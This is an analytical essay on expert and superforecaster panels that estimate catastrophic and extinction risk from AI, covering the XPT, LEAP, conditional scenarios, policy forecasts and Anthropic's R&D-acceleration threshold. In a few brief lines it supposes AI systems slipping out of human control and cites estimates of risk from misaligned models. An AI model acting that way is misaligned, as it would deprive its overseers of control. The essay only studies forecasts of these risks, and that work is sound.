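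Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) reviewed studies with about 530 experts and 580 seed questions. For producing a single best estimate, combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved on a simple average of their medians by 46%, and weighting the distributions by performance improved on it by 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them, which any panel can do. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled experts between panels and showed that luck could not explain the differences in performance.

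The usefulness of performance weights is limited by how closely the seed questions match the question being forecast. An organiser can find good seed questions for next year's cybercrime losses or benchmark scores, but not for human extinction. A panel on AI could therefore reasonably use Cooke's weights for its indicators and equal weights for the extinction question.

### The XPT

The XPT, held from June to October 2022, is the most thorough attempt so far to run a structured panel on existential risk. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. (Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the accompanying tables count 88 superforecasters, so the numbers seem to be swapped.) Analysts chose the experts from about 500 applicants based on their publications and work history. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called the result a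 convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

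All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They explained their answers at every stage, writing more than 5 million words in total.

The organisers offered three kinds of reward. They set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule for the questions that would have resolved by then. For later dates, participants earned money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Cash prizes also went to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. The headline figures for 2100 come from a separate question about participants' own beliefs, and no payment depended on those answers.

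| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

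For a single cause, the expert column shows estimates from specialists in that risk. In the last row, where there was a long record to consult, the two groups agreed, which counts against the idea that experts simply give higher numbers to everything.

The AI rows also show that the experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that the one would lead to the other, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%), but for extinction by 2100 it was only eight times as high.

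Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which reduced the ratio between them from about nine to six.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, which seemed to favour the sceptics. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, it was 0.24%. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. Their higher scores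 are therefore not good evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

Despite their differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they allocated $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, and only in the second of two surveys.

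### Why few people changed their minds

Between the first and last stages, the superforecasters' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about half, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Because both groups lowered their forecasts, the superforecasters moved away from the experts' original median. Karger warned against reading much into the change, because the test that made it look statistically significant treated the forecasts as independent.

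Some of the change may come from people dropping out rather than being persuaded. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%. If the four most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% without anybody changing their mind. Karger thought that the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much and that the final figures were still representative.

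The tournament report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), treats the lack of convergence as its main scientific puzzle. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that participants failed to converge because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They may have done so more freely on distant questions because no result would ever embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

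That pattern fits the explanation, but it fits others too. Someone who sincerely expects the danger to begin in the 2040s will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, whatever those opinions are. The evidence concerns only the worried side, although the sceptics moved just as little towards their opponents.

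Participants mostly blamed the format. Several wrote in comments on the Institute's announcement that they had argued in slow threads with a dozen or so anonymous usernames. One waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another suspected that the stage in separate teams had made people stubborn out of loyalty to their team. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Some experts cited the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, superforecasters replied that these were one man's opinion, and neither side made any more progress.

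A better format would probably have improved the arguments, but the adversarial collaboration suggests it would not have produced agreement. Participants in that collaboration spent far longer on AI alone and talked on video calls, and they hardly converged either.

Critics also complained about how little the participants knew about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, complained instead that the worried camp's knowledge of machine learning was superficial. Both could be right, because each participant saw only part of the tournament.

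ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out after the tournament, but when the Institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, they mostly kept their estimates. This suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. The experts were better at forecasting AI benchmarks, but the superforecasters' doubts were more about harm than about progress.

McCluskey also complained that the organisers had participants try to persuade each other on 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Karger has since come to a similar view and would ask fewer questions and structure the debates more.

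The remaining explanation is that the two groups began with different worldviews. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war. This could be reasonable, since AI might make the other dangers worse, or it could reflect temperament. Recruitment probably widened the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection may also have narrowed the gap. Karger suspected that the most worried experts were too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting.

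Different starting assumptions are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because it persisted despite more time, better conversation and a year of dramatic news. A commissioner should therefore not pay for months of debate hoping for one agreed number. A shorter debate is still worthwhile because it exposes mistakes and produces reasons that outsiders can examine.

### LEAP, a standing panel

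LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, without a debate. Karger had drawn this lesson from the XPT for a later study of nuclear risk. If experts leave during a long discussion and those who stay barely change their minds, it is better to survey them once and come back later.

The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants give reasons for their forecasts. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts would still be very unsure even if they all agreed.

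Asking the same people twice makes it possible to tell changes in opinion from changes in the panel's membership. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

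AI has progressed faster than the panel forecast. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026. In the spring survey, experts forecast that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The same survey asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. This question avoids the earlier confusion between vote shares and probabilities, but the answers are still forecasts of what the panel will say.

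Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The median expert gave the smaller AI harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. This reverses the pattern in the XPT, where superforecasters were less worried than experts. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

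The Forecasting Research Institute then asked about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for separate forecasts under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

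| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the experts put the risk of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%. The risk from other causes is then about 5% in both scenarios, so the experts seem to treat AI as adding to a fairly constant background risk. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

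The XPT's AI experts had given a 12% chance of the same kind of AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even for the rapid scenario, although AI had advanced much faster in the meantime than most forecasters expected. The figures most likely differ because the two panels recruited different kinds of expert, since LEAP sought out prominent academics, economists and policy specialists. The slightly different wording could also explain the gap, or the experts may have found reasons for optimism.

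### What a scenario can do instead of a proxy

People can use a good proxy to identify which of several futures they are in. If those futures are written as scenarios, panelists can state in advance what they would conclude about the risk in each one. By 2030, the pace of AI progress will be much clearer than the chance of catastrophe, so whoever commissions the panel can collect risk forecasts for several rates of progress now and later use the one that fits the rate observed.

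Scenarios also separate two disagreements that a single number mixes together. Suppose a reader gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and assumes that the risk under moderate progress is 5%. Using LEAP's figures for the other two, the overall risk by 2100 is

0.30 × 2% + 0.45 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% ≈ 5.4%

A reader who expects faster progress might use probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, which gives a risk of 7.7%. Even someone certain of rapid progress would get only 10%. Anyone who puts the risk at 30% must therefore disagree with LEAP's median expert about how dangerous advanced AI is, and arguing about the pace of progress won't settle that disagreement.

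The method also works for harms that don't involve mass death, such as the spread of authoritarian rule. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

But the difference between 2% and 10% doesn't measure what slowing AI down would achieve. A world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition, weaker regulation or luckier researchers, and the forecasts reflect those differences too. A law that slowed the most careful companies could leave the risk unchanged or increase it. To learn what a policy would do, the commissioner has to ask for the risk with and without it in the same scenario.

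Scenarios also cannot show that the conditional forecasts are right. If progress turns out to be slow, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed rapid progress. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so we could know which one came true without knowing whether anyone had lost control of AI. Events may also fit none of the scenarios, for instance if AI transforms mathematics and software while robots remain clumsy.

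The survey's layout could also exaggerate the difference. People who see "slow" and "rapid" side by side may feel they should give different numbers. An organiser can check this by showing a random half of the panel only one scenario each. If the "slow" and "rapid" forecasts differ less in that half than among people who saw both, the layout produced part of the difference.

### From benchmark scores to harm

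A panel can also connect a precise measurement of an AI capability to the harm that capability might cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, does this for cyberattacks. It followed a pilot in which experts estimated probabilities using results from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions.

The later study models nine kinds of attack and divides each into steps. A Delphi panel of human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how AI with given scores on Cybench and a second benchmark would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do. A simulation then drew many random values from these uncertain estimates to produce a range of possible harm. The results suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective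 and lets attackers reach more targets.

In an invented example, 100 groups without AI each attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. The experts judge that an AI with a certain benchmark score would raise these figures to 150 groups, 12 attacks each, an 8% success rate and $2.5 million per success. Annual damage would then be $360 million, or 3.6 times as high, even though no single factor rose by more than 60%. Errors multiply too, so if all four new estimates are 20% too high, the total is about twice what it should be.

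The main advantage of this approach is that anyone can see which estimate they disagree with and replace it. It also directly addresses the gap between capability and harm, but it relies on experts' judgement to do so, and nobody has yet checked their estimates against actual losses. Using language models in place of experts doesn't solve this, since they may have learned from the same sources and share the same mistakes.

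In Wave 9, LEAP asked respondents directly about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Many respondents thought that deception, such as deepfakes and personalised fraud, would drive the increase. A model built on hacking benchmarks could easily miss losses from deception, so anyone commissioning a forecast should ask a panel to name the main routes to harm before choosing a benchmark.

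The approach doesn't extend well to extinction. Cyberattacks happen every day, so the experts have a baseline to adjust. There is no such baseline for an AI system killing everyone, so they would have to invent both the baseline and the adjustment.

### Signs of a badly run panel

A reader can spot many failures from the published report, and a commissioner can look for the rest while the panel is still running:

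- The report says how many people finished, but not how many declined the invitation or left at each stage.
- The organiser didn't save the answers that members gave before the discussion, so nobody can tell what the discussion changed.
- Members' numbers move together while their written reasons stay the same. They are probably conforming.
- Impossible answers survive. Some XPT participants gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, and one forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.
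- Members have more questions than time. One XPT participant spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast. At that rate, 59 questions would take nearly 90 hours.
- The organiser weights members by their answers to seed questions that have little to do with the risk.
- The report calls the members "experts" without saying what they are experts in. A specialist in industrial robots may know no more about engineered pandemics than the reader does.
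- The organiser rewrites the question or changes the method of combining answers after seeing the forecasts.
- The panel contains two camps, but the report gives only one number.

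## Using the forecasts in decisions

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require safety tests for new AI models, and a panel has estimated the risk of catastrophe with and without the requirement. Choosing the option with the lower estimate could be a mistake. The government needs to know how passing the law would change the risk, but the forecasters may have estimated how high they would think the risk was if they saw the law pass.

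### Observing a policy and adopting it

Karger and colleagues illustrate this problem with face masks in their paper on reciprocal scoring. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is killing many people. A forecaster told to assume a mask mandate may therefore infer that the outbreak is severe and predict more deaths than if told to assume no mandate, even if they are sure that masks save lives.

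The invented figures below show how large the error can be.

| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this outbreak | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 320,000 | 80,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes a mandate | 80% | 20% |

If we know only that the government imposed a mandate, the outbreak is 80% likely to be severe, and we should expect 0.8 × 320,000 + 0.2 × 80,000, or 272,000 deaths. If we know only that it didn't, we should expect 160,000. The mandate therefore seems to cause 112,000 additional deaths, although it cuts deaths by a fifth whether the outbreak is severe or mild.

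Karger and colleagues' solution is to ask for a baseline forecast, then for a forecast that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately, with all else equal. Forecasters then can't treat adoption as evidence about the outbreak, and the second forecast is 200,000 deaths.

Using an ordinary forecast as the baseline can understate a policy's benefit, because the forecast already allows for the chance that the government will act anyway. Here the ordinary forecast would be 216,000 deaths, which makes the mandate seem to save only 16,000 lives. Without a mandate, the expected number of deaths is 250,000, so the true saving is 50,000. Karger and colleagues mention a version with a third question, which assumes that the government doesn't adopt the policy immediately. This question is worth adding whenever adoption is already likely.

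The word "immediately" matters because a delay would bring the confusion back. If forecasters had been asked in March 2020 about a mandate starting a year later, they would have had to imagine every state the pandemic might be in by then. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax that would work well but looks useless because politicians won't pass it until Florida is under water.

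A forecasting question about the effects of an AI law should describe the law as already in force, with a stated budget and regulator, because a law can't take full effect overnight. The question should also specify whether to count later reactions, such as companies moving abroad. Forecasts that only assume a state of the world, like LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, don't show what effect a law would have.

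Forecasts of what will happen with a policy and without it can't both be scored, because the government either adopts the policy or doesn't. Teams can instead predict each other's estimates, as they did in the pandemic-policy tournament. But Karger and colleagues think a shared mistake is a greater danger when forecasting policy effects than in ordinary forecasting, where real outcomes eventually reveal the mistake.

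### How much risk a policy removes

The two forecasts give the policy's absolute risk reduction:

absolute risk reduction = probability without the policy − probability with the policy

A policy that halves a risk of 1 in 1,000 lowers the probability by 1 in 2,000, while one that halves a risk of 1 in 100,000 lowers it by only 1 in 200,000. An advocate could truthfully say that either policy "cuts the risk by 50%", but the first lowers the probability by 100 times as much.

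Karger and colleagues compare three imaginary policies. The last column, added here, shows the cost of each additional percentage point when moving up from the cheaper option.

| Cost of policy | Risk removed | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 percentage point | $1 million |
| $100 million | 2 percentage points | $99 million |
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | $300 million |

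The cheapest policy removes the most risk per dollar, but Karger and colleagues argue that a policymaker with $100 million to spend on reducing the risk should choose the second policy, because it removes the most risk within the budget. That is right if the policymaker can choose only one policy and has no better use for the $99 million left over after buying the cheapest one. If that $99 million would remove two points from another equally serious risk, it would be better to buy the cheapest policy and spend the rest on the other risk.

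These comparisons depend heavily on the starting risk. Based on the XPT medians, a policy that halved the risk of extinction from AI would reduce it by 1.5 percentage points for the experts and 0.19 for the superforecasters. The two groups could agree about how well the policy works and still disagree about whether it should take priority over work on pandemics.

Forecasters' values can also affect their estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine a $10 billion-a-year system for monitoring asteroids, described either as an existing programme or as a new proposal. An organiser could show each description to half the panel. If forecasters rate the system as more effective when it is described as existing, some of them are probably defending the status quo.

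### A study of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a good example of forecasts designed around a decision. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards.

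| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The last two rows give an absolute risk reduction of 0.85 percentage points a year. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. Subtracting 0.4% from the 1.5% in the second row would be wrong, because that row assumes a different capability.

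Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The baseline of 0.3% therefore rested partly on a mistaken belief about what AI could do.

Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would run into the mask problem again. Participants were imagining the test result arriving by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. Such a surprise would also suggest that AI was advancing faster in general, which may explain some of the increase. A decision-maker should treat 1.5% as a reason to survey the panel again quickly.

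A later survey gives an example of such an update. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecasts were that 12% of novices with only the internet and 27% of those who also had AI would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

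Experts had underestimated AI on a written test, and forecasters then overestimated how much it would help in practice. But the trial is weak evidence of safety. It had 153 participants, so the percentages amount to about five successes without AI and four with it. The models it used were from mid-2025 and are now well out of date.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.)

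The forecasters also said in advance how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A health ministry could decide now what it would do in each case. The panel expected a success rate of only 11% in 2030, but forecasters have often underestimated AI, so the ministry shouldn't assume that these results are far off.

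### When the decimal places don't matter

In the first of these surveys, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. The fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is tiny compared with that 200-fold range. A briefing that gave only the median would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

A decision-maker can check whether the choice changes across the range of forecasts. Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would remove two thirds of the risk.

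| Annual risk | Value of the safeguard per year |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | $33 million |
| 0.3% | $2 billion |
| 1% | $6.7 billion |

On these assumptions, a safeguard costing $20 million a year is worth buying at any of the three estimates, and one costing $10 billion at none of them. More research on the probability could help only with options in between, such as one costing $1 billion.

Verbal labels can obscure as much about a risk as decimals can. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without numbers for these labels, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

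Some policymakers may ignore any probability below about 1%. Karger and colleagues would educate them rather than inflate the forecast, and one honest way to do this is to state the risk over a longer period. For example, a risk of 0.3% a year is about 3% over a decade.

### Forecasts as triggers

A decision-maker can also promise in advance to act when a forecast crosses a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes such a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had said that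 its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Acting on a forecast makes sense if protection takes time to build. Suppose AI currently makes research 1.4 times as fast, this factor rises by 0.1 a month, and a company needs new security measures in place when it reaches 2. If the measures take six months to install, the company has to start today, based on a forecast, to finish on time. If it waits until it observes a factor of 2, it will finish in a year, when the factor is 2.6.

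The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Even the observed speed-up was hard for them to establish at Anthropic:

- In February, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had saturated most of the relevant tests (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).
- In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. From one indicator in it, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97.
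- METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

METR carried out that review as part of an 11-week study of the speed-up, between August and October, with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. The choice of method could therefore determine whether the company is judged to have crossed the threshold.

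The definition of the threshold could also affect whether it has been met. If it refers to the total pace, a doubling meets it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the threshold refers only to AI's contribution, a doubling counts as a factor of roughly 1.8 and falls short.

Outsiders also couldn't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This is much better than redacting it without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

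Companies may have reasons to announce a threshold early as well as late. Yang (2026) observes in the Chinese-language *Anthropic may soon reach the threshold of AI significantly accelerating R&D* that such disclosures let Anthropic emphasise its technical strength to investors and warn them that safety constraints could slow its business.

An outsider could check a trigger much more easily if the company did the following:

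- Publish the data sources and calculation in advance, and say what happens if the range of estimates includes the threshold.
- State expectations as probabilities with dates, such as "at least a 30% chance that the pace will have doubled by June 2027". Someone can then score them.
- Let an outside evaluator see the evidence and publish its own conclusion.
- Name the action and its deadline. In early November, Anthropic said it was considering policy changes to preserve human control, but outsiders can't check a promise to consider something.
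- Treat the threshold as met if the company can't produce the evidence by the deadline.

The probability at which to act should depend on the cost of a false alarm. If preparing costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth doing once the chance of that loss exceeds 10%, well before the event becomes more likely than not.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a mistake afterwards, because the disaster didn't happen. Sempere calls this the "prevention paradox" in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, and also mentions a related problem with fixed points.

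Suppose the risk of some disaster is 10% if a government does nothing and 2% if it acts, and the government will act only if the panel's published forecast is above 5%. Any forecast above 5% leads the government to act, which lowers the risk to 2%, and any forecast of 5% or lower leaves the risk at 10%, so no forecast the panel publishes can be correct.

If the government's response is more gradual, there may be a forecast that remains correct after the government responds to it. For example, if the chance of action is ten times the published forecast, the panel can correctly publish 5.6%. But readers wouldn't learn that the risk is 10% without action, which is what the government needs to know. The panel should publish forecasts of the risk with and without action and, if anyone needs an overall figure, the chance that the government will act.

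If the government acts and a decade passes without a disaster, that will be only weak evidence about whether the warning was justified. The panel puts the chance of avoiding a disaster at 98% if the government acts, and a sceptic who always thought the risk was negligible puts it at nearly 100%. Evidence about the safeguard itself is more useful, such as how many dangerous orders a screening system blocked.

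A low forecast can also lead to decisions that raise the risk. A panel may put a risk at 0.4% because it assumes that safeguards will stay in place, and a government may then cut funding for those safeguards because the risk is only 0.4%. Forecasters should always list the safeguards they assume.

### Questions that could help an attacker

Some forecasts would help the people they are meant to stop. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to run a contest to forecast which pathogens could be altered to do the most harm. Intelligence agencies might consider running one in secret, but only if its value for developing countermeasures outweighed the risk of a leak.

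They reject allowing all research, which would let the dangers grow too large, and banning anything with an imaginable misuse, which would stop nearly everything, including work on defence. They propose asking each side what would change its mind. One group might estimate a 0.1% chance that new weapons will outpace defences, while another estimates 99.9%. If both would restrict research once that chance exceeded 1%, the groups agree about how much danger is acceptable and should focus on the evidence about weapons and defences.

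Karger and colleagues' working rule is to slow down when leading scientists warn of a danger, as they have about engineered pandemics, and otherwise to go ahead. This rule is workable when scientists broadly agree, but it gives little guidance on AI because scientists disagree about its risks.

A commissioner can reduce the danger by separating the numbers from the reasons. An attacker learns very little from an estimate of the total risk, or of how much screening would reduce it, but could learn a lot from a forecaster's explanation of which defence is weakest. A security specialist should therefore read the questions before the panel sees them, and the written reasons before anyone publishes them. If the specialist removes something, the report should say so and state whether the conclusions depend on the removed material, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions.

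### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the field has achieved little for the money spent on it. The author estimates that funders connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Charities that distribute malaria nets can point to lives saved, and animal welfare groups to hens out of cages, but the author knows of hardly any forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. The author also suggests that forecasting feels productive because it is fun, and argues that if it worked, funders would mainly be paying teams to answer important questions rather than paying for more platforms and tools.

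The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In the best public example, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. It did so partly because XPT participants had predicted that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks had turned out not to be a crux in the argument about AI's impact. However, Coefficient Giving also funds forecasting research, so it was an unusually receptive audience.

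The chief executive also conceded "genuine uncertainty" about whether the research would have enough impact in future. One critic in the discussion said that the reply contained little beyond its arguments about AI, and that showing a forecast had influenced a policy doesn't show that the influence was good. The original author added that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it.

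Others thought the critics had set the wrong standard. A commenter on *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* cited examples of forecasts or forecasting methods informing decisions by UK ministerial teams, senior US officials, safety teams at AI companies, and funds that give away tens of millions of dollars a year. The examples don't show what these groups would have done otherwise. Another participant, who works on a platform for predicting research results, was confident that organisations spending more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but expected most to do nothing substantial with them.

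Organisations may be partly to blame when forecasts go unused. One commenter claimed to know of more than 150 that had produced forecasts and then ignored them, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. If that claim is right, more accurate forecasts won't help much, and a commissioner should find out who has the authority to act on them before hiring forecasters.

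*Forecasting Best Practices*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes more modest uses of forecasting. In it, two RAND analysts discuss an internal tournament in which they did well. Joseph Matveyenko had not yet used the tournament's forecasts directly in research, but he had used similar methods to study past events and found that breaking a question into parts exposed hidden assumptions. He thought forecasts three to 12 months ahead could help with tactical and operational decisions. Chris Adams saw little practical value in questions about extremely unlikely events. Instead of asking whether there will be a drone strike, he would ask how many drones Americans will register, because the aviation regulator publishes monthly figures that can reveal a change.

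That advice is sensible for routine analysis, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs some estimate of the unlikely event, even a poor one. Sempere suggests asking forecasters to study a subject in depth and write a report that contains predictions, because a bare list of probabilities rarely fits the decision at hand. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the critical post went further and preferred work that is valuable mainly for new ways of thinking about AI and less for specific numbers.

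The critics are right that there is little public evidence that forecasts have led to better decisions. In 2022, Karger and colleagues suggested that their methods might help reduce a 10% risk of extinction to 5.7%, compared with 8% using ordinary expert advice. They called these figures guesswork, and none of the public examples tests them. Forecasts may have improved decisions in confidential cases, but outsiders can't give those cases much weight.

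A commissioner can collect better evidence of whether forecasts affect decisions with very little effort. Before the panel reports, the decision-maker writes down what they would do if the panel estimated the risk at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and what they would do with no forecast. If all the answers are the same, the commissioner can cancel the panel and save the money. Otherwise, anyone can later compare the answers with the actual decision.
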